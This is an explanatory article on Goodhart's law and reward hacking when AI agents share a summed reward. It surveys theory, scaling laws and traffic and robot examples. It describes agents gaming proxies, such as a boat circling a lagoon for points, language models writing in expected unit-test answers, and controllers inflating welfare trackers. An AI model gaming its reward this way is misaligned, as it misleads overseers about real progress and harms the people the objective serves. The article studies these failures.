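# Goodhart's Law and Reward Hacking When AI Agents Optimise a Shared Utilitarian Reward

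## What are a shared reward, a utilitarian objective and Goodhart's law?

Goodhart's law is the tendency of a measure to stop tracking its goal once it becomes a target. Its best-known form in artificial intelligence is reward hacking, in which a system that learns from a score finds a way to raise the score without achieving its designers' goal, or even while harming that goal. The textbook cases involve one system and one score, but designers also give whole teams of systems a single score, such as the total output of a group of robots or the summed welfare of everyone a service affects. Every member of the team then learns to raise the same imperfect score.

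### One reward for a whole team

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error. An agent, such as a game-playing program, a robot or a language model, observes its situation and takes an action. It then receives a number called a reward, and training makes the actions that led to high rewards more likely. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose actions. Since an action may lead to reward only much later, training usually aims to maximise a discounted sum of rewards, $r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$, where $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1 and makes distant rewards count for less. Anything the designers care about but leave out of the reward has no direct effect on what the agent learns.

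When several agents act in the same environment, each agent's reward depends on what the others do. Whether the agents help or fight one another depends on how the designers wrote the rewards. *Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Decision Making*, a survey by Rădulescu, Mannion and colleagues (2019), distinguishes competitive settings, where one agent's win is another's loss; mixed settings, where the agents' rewards can be related in any way; and cooperative settings, where all agents have the same reward function, $R_1 = \dots = R_n = R$. Its examples of cooperative problems are urban traffic control, air traffic control and the scheduling of electricity generators. In each, many controllers run parts of one system, and the designers care how the whole system performs.

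Amato (2024), in *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution*, describes the usual formal model of cooperation between agents. At every step, each agent picks an action using only what it can observe locally. The environment then changes, each agent gets a new local observation, and the team gets one number as its shared reward. A solution is a joint policy, meaning one policy for each agent. *Preference-Guided Cooperation in Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still starts from this model, and adds that each agent affects its teammates' learning as well as their surroundings.

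"Cooperative" has a narrower meaning here than in ordinary speech. Amato writes, "The shared reward function makes the problem cooperative". The agents need not communicate or be disposed to help anyone. The problem can still be hard with a shared reward. In the worst case, the computation needed to find the best joint policy grows roughly doubly exponentially, far faster than for a single agent that can see everything. In practice, teams therefore settle for joint policies that are good rather than optimal.

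### Two kinds of utilitarian total

A shared reward often takes the form of a sum, and researchers then call it utilitarian. In multi-agent research the word is mostly a term of arithmetic. Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, follow common usage when they define utilitarian welfare as the unweighted sum of the rewards of all $n$ agents:

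$$U = R_1 + R_2 + \dots + R_n$$

They also show how to turn a group of separately rewarded agents into a team. Let each agent keep a share $s$ of its own reward and divide the rest equally among the other $n-1$. Agent $i$ then receives

$$R'_i = sR_i + \frac{1-s}{n-1}\sum_{j \neq i} R_j$$

When $s = 1/n$, the weight on each other agent's reward is $(1 - 1/n)/(n-1) = 1/n$, so every agent receives $U/n$. An action that increases what one agent receives therefore increases what every agent receives by the same amount.

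In ethics, utilitarianism concerns the welfare of people and other beings that can fare well or badly, and these are usually not the AI agents themselves. Suppose a city trains its traffic-light controllers to raise the total welfare of everyone on the roads. Unlike a game score, a driver's welfare isn't available as a number, so somebody has to estimate it, perhaps from waiting times at sensors or from a survey. If the estimate relies on sensors, a pedestrian they don't detect adds nothing to the total.

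The sum over agents can be a poor measure of the sum over people. Suppose each controller earns a point for every car that passes its junction. $U$ is then the number of cars passing all the junctions, with a car counted once per junction. Signal timings that push drivers onto a longer route through more junctions will raise $U$ and make those drivers worse off.

Rădulescu and colleagues make a related distinction between what the agents receive and the utility that a system's users get from the outcome. In their commuting example, a taxi costs 20 and takes 10 units of time, while a train costs 5 and takes 30. Which is better depends on how a traveller weighs time against money. Any single number that a team optimises includes such a weighting, whether or not anyone chose it deliberately.

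### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law comes from monetary policy. In the early 1970s central banks began to set targets for the money supply. There are several ways to measure money, and each country chose the measure that had so far shown the steadiest relationship with national income, and hence with inflation. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down. The oil shock and the property boom and bust of 1973–74 could explain some of this, but the British economist Charles Goodhart noticed that the breakdown seemed worst for whichever measure a country had chosen as its target.

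Goodhart stated the law at a conference in Sydney in July 1975, in a paper that the Reserve Bank of Australia published the following year. He wrote that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon ...". In his own account, *Goodhart's law* (2018), he calls this a "humorous, throwaway line" based on some limited observation, not deeper analysis. Others took it seriously, mostly in the social sciences and mostly in Britain.

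The best-known wording of Goodhart's law comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's *'Improving ratings'* (1997), a paper on the spread of audit through British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Arguably before Goodhart, the American psychologist Donald Campbell formulated a similar law about social statistics, which holds that the more weight decisions put on an indicator, the more people will corrupt it. In one of his examples, a school programme in Texarkana paid contractors according to pupils' gains on a test, and the contractors taught the pupils the answers.

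Read literally, Strathern's sentence is too strong, because plenty of measures remain useful as targets so long as nobody pushes on them very hard. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) complain that the term has stretched, perhaps to the point of ambiguity. They define a Goodhart effect more exactly, as what occurs when optimisation makes the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy collapse. They add that the effect's importance depends on how much power goes into optimising the proxy, which Strathern's version leaves out.

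In the economic and social cases, the people being measured have their own interests. Banks adjust to a new rule, and teachers want to keep their jobs. The authorities have interests too. *Goodhart's law* notes that authorities who set a target often want to show that they have met it, and may go easy on manipulation they notice. A reinforcement learning agent need not start with any such interest. It can learn to pursue only the reward its designers gave it and still behave in ways they did not intend.

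### The proxy reward and the boat race

The true goal is what the designers want. They can rarely compute it, so they train on a proxy reward that they can compute. The grader is the program, model or person that computes the proxy. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) writes the true reward as $r^*$ and the proxy as $\tilde{r}$, and calls a reward misspecified when the proxy fails to preserve the ordering of outcomes under the true reward. This means that the grader scores some outcome higher than another that the designers prefer. The survey also defines a "proxy gap", $r^* - \tilde{r}$, but this difference is meaningful only if the two rewards are on the same scale. For example, a proxy that doubled the true reward would have a large gap and do no harm.

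The standard illustration comes from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), a post by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei about an agent the company trained to play the boat-racing video game CoastRunners. Human players understand that the goal is to finish the race, preferably ahead of the other boats. But the game gives points for hitting targets along the course, not for progress around it. OpenAI assumed that the score would reflect how well the agent raced.

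The agent found a secluded lagoon with three targets and circled there, timing its turns to hit each target just as it reappeared. It caught fire, rammed other boats and travelled in the wrong direction, yet its score was on average 20 per cent higher than that of human players. Anyone who looked only at the scores would have concluded that OpenAI had built a superhuman racer. The score was also higher than any boat could reach by completing the course in the normal way, so more training under this reward would not have led the agent to race properly.

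*AI Finds A Way* (2026), which looks back at the case, notes that using a game's own score as the reward was standard practice at the time. It also asks whether the agent would have learned to go in circles if the targets had been elsewhere or the track had had no lagoon. It quite possibly would not have, in which case the same scoring rule could be adequate on one track and useless on another, and designers who tested it only on the first would get no warning.

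Similar behaviour also occurs outside games. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) lists the boat alongside language models that pass unit tests (small automatic checks on a program) by writing in the expected answers instead of code that works in general. *Better Call Reward* (2026) studies a legal reasoning model whose proxy reward favoured certain surface features of its answers. The model produced those features, and over about 15,000 reward calculations the proxy reward rose from −0.5 to +1.7 while the true reward stayed near zero. In the second half of training, the proxy averaged 1.02 and the true reward 0.03.

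The legal model's performance on its task stayed flat while its score rose steadily. Some formal definitions of reward hacking require the true reward to fall, so they would exclude this case. The broader usage includes it, because it covers raising the proxy in any way that fails to advance the true goal or harms it. That usage seems right for practical purposes, since a team that treats the rising score as progress will be misled whether the true reward falls or stays flat.

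### Agents that agree, and a measure that is wrong

All of this can happen with a single agent. Having many agents raises a second, older worry, that they will work against one another, and a shared reward mainly addresses that worry.

The technical name for the worry is a social dilemma. The definition that Willis and colleagues use has three conditions: the group does better when any one agent cooperates, each agent can sometimes do better for itself by defecting, and all agents prefer universal cooperation to universal defection. In Commons Harvest, one of their test games, up to seven agents pick apples for a reward of 1 per apple. Apples grow back faster where more of them remain, and a patch never recovers once the agents strip it bare. The agent that picks an apple gets the whole reward, but the slower regrowth leaves fewer apples for everybody. With two to four self-interested agents,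 the orchard survived. With five to seven, the agents learned to eat everything quickly, which left no apples for anyone.

Pooling the rewards changes this. Suppose that when an agent takes the last apple in a patch, it gains 1 apple, but the seven agents together lose 5 future apples, spread evenly among them. With individual rewards, the picker gains $1 - 5/7$, or about 0.29, so it takes the apple. With pooled rewards, each agent's reward changes by $(1-5)/7$, or about −0.57, so the picker leaves the apple alone.

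Experiments support this. In a seven-agent apple-harvesting game, Willis and colleagues gradually lowered the share of its own reward that each agent kept. When agents kept 46 per cent, the group's total reward averaged 208 and varied enormously between training runs. When they kept 29 per cent, it averaged 540 and varied much less. The group got most of the benefit without complete pooling, which would have left each agent with 14 per cent.

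This is good evidence that sharing rewards can remove conflict among agents, but it doesn't test the quality of the measure, because the researchers reward agents for apples and also judge success by total apples. A real orchard's owner might care about the soil, next year's crop, or whether the apple counter can count the same apple twice. Agreement among the agents would not reduce the gap between the measure and those goals.

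Teams of agents that share a reward also fail in more ordinary ways. Agents that each see only part of their environment may coordinate badly, or one may learn to do little while the rest earn its reward, which researchers call free-riding. Unlike reward hacking, which produces a high score, these failures usually produce a low one, so designers can see that something is wrong.

*A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026), which concerns teams of AI agents that carry out research, treats reward hacking as a property of the evaluator (the grader) rather than of the agents. This separates the two problems but slightly overstates the case. The same paper reports that the gap between proxy and goal widens as optimisation pressure grows, and that pressure comes from training the agents. Still, the CoastRunners lagoon and its three targets existed before OpenAI trained an agent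 on the game. If OpenAI had entered seven boats with one pooled score, the boats would have had no reason to compete for those targets, but they still would have gained no points by finishing the race.

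## Why does a measure stop tracking the goal when it is optimised hard?

A proxy reward usually tracks the true goal well enough in the situations its designers had in mind. Training searches for the behaviour that scores highest, which may fall far outside those situations. Nearly all the theory of this problem deals with a single optimiser, either one agent or one person choosing among options. It applies to a team to the extent that the team acts as one optimiser, which a shared reward encourages.

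### Four ways for a measure to fail

Manheim and Garrabrant sort Goodhart effects into four variants by what makes the measure stop tracking the goal. A city's traffic-light controllers, all learning from one shared reward, can illustrate each variant.

The regressional variant comes from noise. If a measure equals the goal plus a random error, picking options with a high measure also picks options with a lucky error. Suppose the city tries out a hundred joint policies, one per day, and keeps the one with the shortest average journey. That policy is probably better than most, but it probably also ran on a quiet day. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of theoretical problems about agents that are part of the world they act on, gives the example of drafting basketball players on height alone. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this variant the most fundamental because every inexact measure has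 it.

The extremal variant arises when optimisation pushes a system outside the range in which the measure tracked the goal. Suppose the controllers earn reward for keeping each stop at a red light short. Among the timings the city has used, shorter stops went with faster journeys. The controllers learn to switch the lights every few seconds. Each stop is very short, but only a car or two gets through on each green, so drivers stop many times at every junction. Extremal failures can happen because the designers fitted too simple a relationship to too little data, or because the relationship changes beyond some threshold, as when the wind exceeds what a wind gauge can register. *Embedded Agency* rates extremal failures as harder to anticipate than regressional ones, because behaviour changes sharply as the system scales up.

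In the causal variant, acting on the measure destroys the relationship that made it informative. On days with little congestion, buses run on time and cars move freely, so bus punctuality is a good indicator of overall traffic. The city rewards the controllers for punctuality, and they learn to give every approaching bus a green light. Buses become punctual, but cars move no faster. Punctuality was correlated with traffic flow because congestion delays both buses and cars, and the controllers have learned to improve punctuality without reducing congestion. This can happen even if the city understood its historical data perfectly.

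The adversarial variant requires somebody with different goals. For example, a taxi firm might fit its cars with copies of buses' transponders to get the green lights that buses get. Manheim and Garrabrant also include cases where the incentive itself causes the problem, as in the (possibly apocryphal) story that British officials in colonial India paid for dead cobras, so people bred cobras to collect the money. In their notation, an incentive gives an agent the combined goal $G_A + M$, where $G_A$ is what the agent already wanted and $M$ is the measure. A controller that has learned only from the shared reward has no $G_A$, so it pursues only $M$.

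These variants often occur together. *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2018) extends the scheme to several agents, which can encounter the failures by accident or exploit them deliberately.

### The best of N noisy options

In a simple model of the regressional case, each of $N$ options has a true value $V$, drawn from a standard normal distribution (a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1). The grader sees only a score, $S = V + E$, where $E$ is an independent error with the same distribution. Somebody then picks the option with the highest score.

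Because $V$ and $E$ have the same distribution, on average each accounts for half of any given score:

$$\mathbb{E}[V \mid S = s] = \frac{s}{2}$$

The scores have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}$, and the largest of 100 standard normal draws averages about 2.51. The winning score therefore averages $2.51 \times 1.41$, or about 3.5, and the winner's true value averages about 1.8.

| Number of options | Winning score | True value of the winner | True value of the best option |
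|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 3.2 |
| 10,000 | 5.4 | 2.7 | 3.9 |

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general rule that when errors are normally distributed, the share of the score that comes from true value is $\mathrm{Var}(V) / (\mathrm{Var}(V) + \mathrm{Var}(E))$, where $V$ is the true value and $E$ is the error. If the error had three times the variance of the true value, only a quarter of the winning score would come from true value.

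The gap between score and value widens as $N$ grows, so anyone who takes the scores at face value will be more and more disappointed. *Embedded Agency* calls this the easiest form of Goodhart's law to beat ("just use Bayes"), which here means halving every score. Halving the scores corrects the forecast but doesn't improve the choice, because their order stays the same. With 100 options, the person still gets a value of 1.8, where a perfect grader would have found 2.5.

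Even so, the true value rises all the way down the table. With errors like these, more selection always helps, though by less and less. Gao and colleagues point out that such noise alone cannot make the true reward rise and then fall. That reversal needs another cause, such as one of the other variants or, as *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows, errors far more prone to extreme values than the goal is.

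### Proxies that can never mislead

Designers might hope to avoid reversals altogether by finding a proxy that is simpler than the true reward but never conflicts with it. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, worked out when such a proxy exists. Write $J_1(\pi)$ and $J_2(\pi)$ for the total discounted reward that a policy $\pi$ earns on average under two reward functions. The pair of rewards is hackable if there are two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

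$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

Switching from $\pi$ to $\pi'$ then raises one reward and lowers the other. If no switch between two policies does this, the pair of rewards is unhackable.

Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each with a true reward of 1. If the proxy gives 1 for the attic and 0 for the other rooms, the pair of rewards is hackable, because cleaning only the attic has a higher proxy reward than cleaning the other two rooms but a lower true reward. If the proxy gives 1 each for the attic and the bedroom and 0 for the kitchen, the pair is unhackable. The robot gains nothing under the proxy by cleaning the kitchen, but no set of rooms has a higher proxy reward than another and a lower true reward.

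That result holds only if the robot makes a definite choice about each room. If it can also act at random, one policy is to clean the attic half the time and nothing else, and another is to always clean the kitchen and nothing else. The first earns more than the second under the proxy (0.5 against 0) but less under the true reward (0.5 against 1), so this pair of reward functions is hackable.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this happens in general. A policy's expected reward is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each state, and a policy that can randomise can adjust those frequencies by tiny amounts in many directions. Unless the proxy and the true reward agree about every such adjustment, some adjustment will raise one and lower the other. Over the set of all policies, a proxy is therefore unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does, or if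 one of the two rewards is trivial, meaning it gives all policies the same value. The same is true if we consider only policies that score close to the maximum, or only policies that are almost deterministic. But for a finite list of policies, at least two of which behave differently, there is always a non-trivial unhackable proxy that ranks them somewhat differently from the true reward.

The theorem shows only that a harmful switch is possible, not how likely training is to find one or how much damage it would do. The researchers write that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". The definition is also symmetric, so a dishwashing robot's reward counts as hackable if some conceivable policy would solve climate change and leave the dishes dirty. Almost every proxy in use is hackable in this sense, including those that work well, so the label does not distinguish good proxies from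 bad ones.

Skalse and colleagues studied a single decision-maker. Their theorem doesn't directly cover a team, because agents that randomise independently cannot produce every possible joint policy. But if all the teammates' policies stay fixed and the remaining agent can observe the full state, that agent faces an ordinary single-agent problem, and the theorem applies.

### Why the rewards rise together and then part

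Hackability doesn't explain why training on a bad proxy often begins well. Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024) explain this geometrically in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*. They describe each policy by its occupancy measure, a list of how often the policy takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. The achievable lists form a polytope, a many-dimensional solid with flat faces, whose corners correspond to deterministic policies. Since expected reward is linear in these frequencies, each reward function corresponds to a direction in this space. Training moves the policy through the solid, roughly along the path that raises the proxy fastest.

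A made-up case in two dimensions shows the mechanism. A team of cleaning robots has up to 10 working hours a day, of which it spends $x$ on floors and $y$ on kitchens. The true value of its work is $x + 2y$. The proxy is $3x + 2y$, which overrates floors. At the start the team spends one hour on each. The quickest way to raise the proxy is to add three hours of floors for every two of kitchens, and since both kinds of work are useful, the true value rises too, from 3 to 14.2. The team then reaches the boundary, where all 10 hours are used, with 5.8 hours on floors and 4.2 on kitchens.

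From here the proxy can rise only if the team moves time from kitchens to floors. Each hour moved adds 1 to the proxy and subtracts 1 from the true value. Training ends with all 10 hours on floors, a proxy reward of 30 and a true value of 10. The proxy was wrong in the same way from the beginning, but the error did no visible harm while the team had spare time.

In a real problem, the boundary has many faces, and the path turns each time it meets one. Each turn may send it in a direction that lowers the true reward. Karwowski and colleagues prove that the proxy gains less per unit of movement after every turn. They use this result to explain why reversals become more likely as optimisation continues, and to derive a rule for stopping early. But hitting the boundary need not cause a reversal. If the true value of the robots' work were $2.1x + 2y$, moving hours from kitchens to floors would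 still raise it slightly. In general, the closer the proxy's direction is to the true reward's, the less likely a reversal is.

To estimate how often optimising a proxy harder ends up lowering the true reward, Karwowski and colleagues ran experiments on small artificial problems, including grids of up to 14 by 14 squares, grids with a cliff the agent might slip off, branching trees, and randomly generated environments with up to 512 states. For each problem they drew two reward functions at random, treated one as the true reward, and made ten proxies by blending the two in different proportions. They optimised each proxy at increasing strength, collecting 30,400 data points across all the experiments. The true reward peaked and then fell in 19.3 per cent of the experiments.

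Karwowski and colleagues call the effect "common (albeit not universal)". The percentage depends heavily on how they made the proxies. They mixed the goal with random numbers, which designers don't do. The percentage also counts every drop, however small. The experiments are good evidence that a reversal can happen without an ingenious exploit or a powerful model, but we can't infer much from them about how often a carefully designed reward will produce one.

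Even a nearly correct proxy can be unsafe. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes an environment in which an agent can stay in an intermediate state on the way to its real goal. Reaching the goal gives a large reward $M$, but then keeps the agent in an ordinary state for a very long time. Suppose the proxy also gives a small reward for the intermediate state, so that staying there averages $M/20 per step. This is more than the agent averages by reaching the goal, because $M$ is spread over the long time in the ordinary state. The best policy under the proxy therefore never goes to the goal.

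Whether the cleaning robots engaged in reward hacking depends on the definition. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines it relative to a base policy, a trusted reference such as typical human driving. The proxy must correlate with the true reward under the base policy, and reward hacking occurs when the optimised policy earns less true reward than the base policy. If the base policy is one hour on each task, the robots have not hacked the reward, because they finish at 10 against a baseline of 3, even though they lost 4.2 on the way. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes this definition as less strict than that of Skalse and colleagues, under which one misordered pair of policies is enough.

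*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) looks instead for a proxy that rises while independently assessed performance falls, which would catch the robots as soon as they ran out of hours. The paper acknowledges that this test would miss an exploit present from the first step. For monitoring a training run, the fall from the peak seems the most useful signal of the three, provided somebody is measuring the true goal.

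### Goals that the reward leaves out

The robots' proxy included both kinds of work but weighted them wrongly. Other proxies omit something that matters. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, model a world with several attributes that people care about, of which the reward includes only some. People always prefer more of every attribute, but the attributes compete for limited resources.

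Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a content recommendation service whose designers care about ad revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Total utility is the sum of the four. The squares of the four numbers can add up to no more than 100, which represents users' finite attention. The best balance is 5 of each, for a total of 20. Now suppose the designers reward only revenue and engagement, which are easier to measure. If no attribute can fall below zero, the highest possible proxy reward comes from about 7.1 of each and no diversity or well-being, for a total of 14.1. A service that started with plenty of diversity and well-being would improve for a while, because its revenue and engagement were low, and then decline. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell found the same eventual loss whichever two attributes they put in the reward.

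They prove that if the optimisation settles on a final state, every attribute missing from the reward ends up at its minimum. If some diversity remained, for example, the optimiser could give up a little of it and use the freed resources to increase revenue, which would raise its reward.

A second theorem gives the conditions under which an attribute falling to its minimum is disastrous, since it isn't always. The unmentioned attributes must be able to fall far enough, and pushing the world a long way in any direction must lead to states that are either impossible or bad. Optimising the incomplete reward then eventually pushes utility below any given level, however low. When the second condition holds, the usual reason is diminishing returns. Each further unit of revenue is worth less, while the remaining well-being becomes more valuable.

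Without these conditions the result can fail. If each unit of revenue always required giving up one unit of well-being and was always worth twice as much, converting well-being into revenue would raise the total indefinitely. An optimiser that could not affect the unmentioned attributes would also do no harm. The theorem also assumes that nobody revises the reward and that optimisation runs to its limit. It is best read as a warning about scarce resources. Omitting something from the reward is dangerous when the optimiser can raise its score by sacrificing what was omitted. If the reward is a sum of many people's welfare, it can omit a person, whose welfare the optimiser could then sacrifice.

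In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) extend this argument by asking how much information about the true goal a reward must contain. They compare two robots that don't know what people want. The first is a humanoid with an untrained neural network, which also knows nothing about the world and will most likely fall over and lie there. The second is a superintelligent robot that maximises an arbitrary reward and can rearrange the world to suit it. The paper defines a catastrophe as performance below a threshold set between the performance levels of these two robots.

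Marklund and colleagues prove that, under their conditions, a sufficiently capable agent with a fixed reward for outcomes ends in catastrophe unless the reward conveys an impractically large amount of information about the designers' preferences. Under the same conditions, random or simple behaviour is safe, and an agent of limited capability can produce valuable outcomes. The result depends heavily on the kind of setting they have in mind, where the vast majority of possible outcomes are close to worthless, so an optimiser with a slightly wrong target will probably reach a worthless one. Anyone who thinks that good outcomes are common, or that errors in a reward are mostly harmless, has reason to doubt the conclusion. Marklund and colleagues themselves note that most documented cases of reward hacking have been benign.

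### The curves for language models

All of this predicts that true reward may rise and then fall, but not where it will peak. In 2022 Gao and colleagues measured the peak for language models in a setting based on reinforcement learning from human feedback. In that method, people compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model trains on the reward model's scores.

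Human comparisons are expensive, so Gao and colleagues used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges and treated its scores as the true reward. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the gold model's choices to serve as proxies. They then optimised against each proxy, both by picking the highest-scoring of $n$ answers and by reinforcement learning, and measured how the gold score changed.

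They tracked the amount of optimisation by KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another, here the optimised policy from the initial one. With $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence, these formulas fitted the gold scores well:

$$R_{\text{best of } n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The coefficient $\alpha$ controls the early rise and $\beta$ the later decline. For best-of-$n$, the peak is at $d = \alpha / 2\beta$. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula using data up to $n$ = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to $n$ = 60,000.

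They interpret $\beta$ as mostly extremal, meaning that the optimised answers drift away from the kind the proxy was trained on, and the proxy scores them less accurately. Regressional error makes the gold score rise more slowly than the proxy score at first. The best-of-$N$ calculation with normal errors corresponds roughly to $\beta = 0$, where the gold score rises linearly in $d$ and never falls.

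Larger proxies and more comparisons gave higher gold scores. The size of the policy made little difference to over-optimisation, but the researchers tried only two sizes, 1.2 and 6 billion parameters. They left out the adversarial variant because their models, from the GPT-3 series, were too weak to manipulate a proxy deliberately, and they warned that the curves might stop holding once models could. Their method also could not detect a gap between the gold model and what people want. For both reasons, the curves now describe one mechanism better than they forecast how current systems will behave.

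Later studies have found the decline even without a separate reward model. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* reports that direct preference optimisation, which trains a policy directly on the comparisons, degrades in a similar way at high KL divergence. The survey also reports that retraining the reward model on fresh human feedback slows over-optimisation, but each round helps less than the last.

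The effect of policy size now looks more complicated than it did in 2022. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) lists one result in which a model with 6.9 billion parameters over-optimised less than one with 1 billion, and another in which more capable agents often exploited faulty rewards. These results need not conflict, because a larger model may both learn more accurately from comparisons and be better at finding an existing flaw in the reward.

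Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose a formula for the effect of the amount of data, for which Gao and colleagues had no neat formula. They used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and trained proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. They then used each proxy to pick the best of up to 8,192 answers and recorded the highest gold score reached as the number of answers increased. That peak grew linearly with $\sqrt{\log M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons. For the smallest proxy, with noiseless comparisons, the formula explained 99.2 per cent of the variation, against 57.1 per cent for a straight line in $M$. Plain $\log M$ explained 99.0 per cent, so the evidence that the curve flattens is much stronger than the evidence for its exact shape.

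Their theory treats the task as a choice among independent normal draws on the basis of comparisons, much like the best-of-$N$ calculation. It gives an upper limit on the gain in true reward:

$$\Delta \le \sigma \sqrt{2 \min\{K, \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the spread of true rewards, $K$ is the permitted KL divergence from the base policy, and $p$ is the fraction of possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Optimisation and data each set a ceiling, and the lower one applies. Raising $K$ far beyond $\log(pM)$ therefore does not raise the ceiling and risks over-optimising the proxy. The ceiling set by data rises extremely slowly because it grows with the square root of a logarithm. Ignoring the constants, doubling the ceiling set by 1,000 comparisons would take a trillion comparisons.

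## What goes wrong when many people's scores are added into one total?

The total adds up a separate estimate of each person's welfare, so an error in any estimate becomes an error in the total. If the errors are random noise, counting many people helps, because overestimates and underestimates mostly cancel. With 10,000 people and independent errors of about 1 point each, the average is off by only about 0.01. But training favours whatever raises the total, so it selects for overestimates instead of sampling errors at random. A single score that can rise without limit is enough to make training reward the wrong behaviour.

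### Why add people's welfare at all?

The best-known argument for adding people's scores is a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, derive it with an example in which Ann likes apples, Bob likes strawberries, and both like bananas most and coconuts least. The problem is to work out how good it is to give Ann an apple and Bob a strawberry.

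We can put each person's preferences on a scale from 0 (a coconut) to 1 (a banana). Ann's utility for an apple is 0.6 if she is indifferent between an apple and a gamble with a 60 per cent chance of a banana and a 40 per cent chance of a coconut. We assume Bob's utility for a strawberry is 0.8. Overall goodness has its own scale, from 0 (two coconuts) to 1 (two bananas). We also assume that a banana for one of them and a coconut for the other is worth 0.5, whoever gets the banana. An apple for Ann and a coconut for Bob is then worth 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, because Ann values the apple as much as the gamble and Bob gets a coconut either way. By the same reasoning, a strawberry for Bob and a coconut for Ann is worth 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4.

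Now compare two coin tosses. In one, heads gives Ann an apple and Bob a strawberry, and tails gives both of them coconuts. In the other, heads gives Ann an apple and Bob a coconut, while tails gives Ann a coconut and Bob a strawberry. Each person faces the same chances in both tosses. Harsanyi assumes that if two gambles are equally good for everyone, they are equally good overall. He also assumes that a gamble is worth the average of its outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. If $x$ is the value of giving Ann an apple and Bob a strawberry, then

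$$\tfrac{1}{2}x + \tfrac{1}{2}(0) = \tfrac{1}{2}(0.3) + \tfrac{1}{2}(0.4)$$

and $x = 0.7$, which is the weighted sum $0.5 \times 0.6 + 0.5 \times 0.8$. The same steps work for other outcomes and for larger groups. Anyone who accepts the assumptions has to rank outcomes by a weighted sum of individual utilities.

One could resist the theorem by denying that the two tosses are equally good. The second always leaves one person with a coconut while the other enjoys a favourite fruit, and some people will think the first is better because it treats Ann and Bob alike. The economist Amartya Sen objected instead that the theorem's utilities come from choices between gambles and need not be amounts of well-being, and Gustafsson and Kowalczyk accept this objection. For example, if utility is the square root of well-being, two people with 5 units each have a total utility of about 4.5, while one with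 10 and one with nothing have about 3.2. The total utility is higher when the two are equal, although total well-being is 10 in both cases.

The theorem also does not determine the weights. The value of 0.5 for a single banana was an assumption, and weighting everyone equally requires the further assumption that it makes no difference which person has which level of well-being. That assumption makes sense only if we can compare one person's well-being with another's.

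*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) cites Harsanyi's theorem to justify using weighted sums when an AI system's decisions affect many people. This is reasonable, but the theorem concerns people's actual utilities. It gives no reason to expect a sum of estimated utilities to stay accurate once an AI system optimises it.

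### Raising the total without raising welfare

The most direct way to game the total is to inflate somebody's score. Suppose a city's traffic-light controllers share a reward equal to the summed welfare of all road users. The city estimates bus passengers' welfare with trackers that log some "time saved" whenever a bus pulls away from a red light. Controllers that make one bus stop and start twenty times are credited with twenty savings, even though its passengers have lost time. A large population doesn't prevent this, because ten false points for one passenger offset a real loss of one point for each of ten other people.

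The total also depends on the scale each person uses. Suppose Ann scores a northern bus route 8 and a southern route 5, while Bob scores them 4 and 6. The northern route wins 12 to 11. If Bob's survey had used a scale of 0 to 20 instead of 0 to 10, his scores would be 8 and 12, and the southern route would win 17 to 16.

Expected utility theory doesn't determine which scale is right, because the endpoints of each person's scale are arbitrary. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk review several ways to give everyone a common unit, all with drawbacks. One is to count the smallest differences in pleasure a person can notice. More sensitive people then gain more well-being from the same rise in income, so a system that optimised the total would learn to favour them. Another is to measure pleasure by hormone levels or neurons' firing rates, which would reward a system for raising them by any means.

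The total also changes when the set of people changes. Suppose 80 users of a service rate it 7 and 20 rate it 2, for a total of 600 and an average of 6. If the 20 unhappy users leave, the average rises to 7, though nobody is better off. The total falls to 560, so a system that maximises a sum of positive scores has no reason to drive people away. But it can raise the total by adding unhappy users, since signing up 50 more people who rate the service 1 raises the total from 600 to 650. If scores can be negative, removing anyone with a negative score also raises the total.

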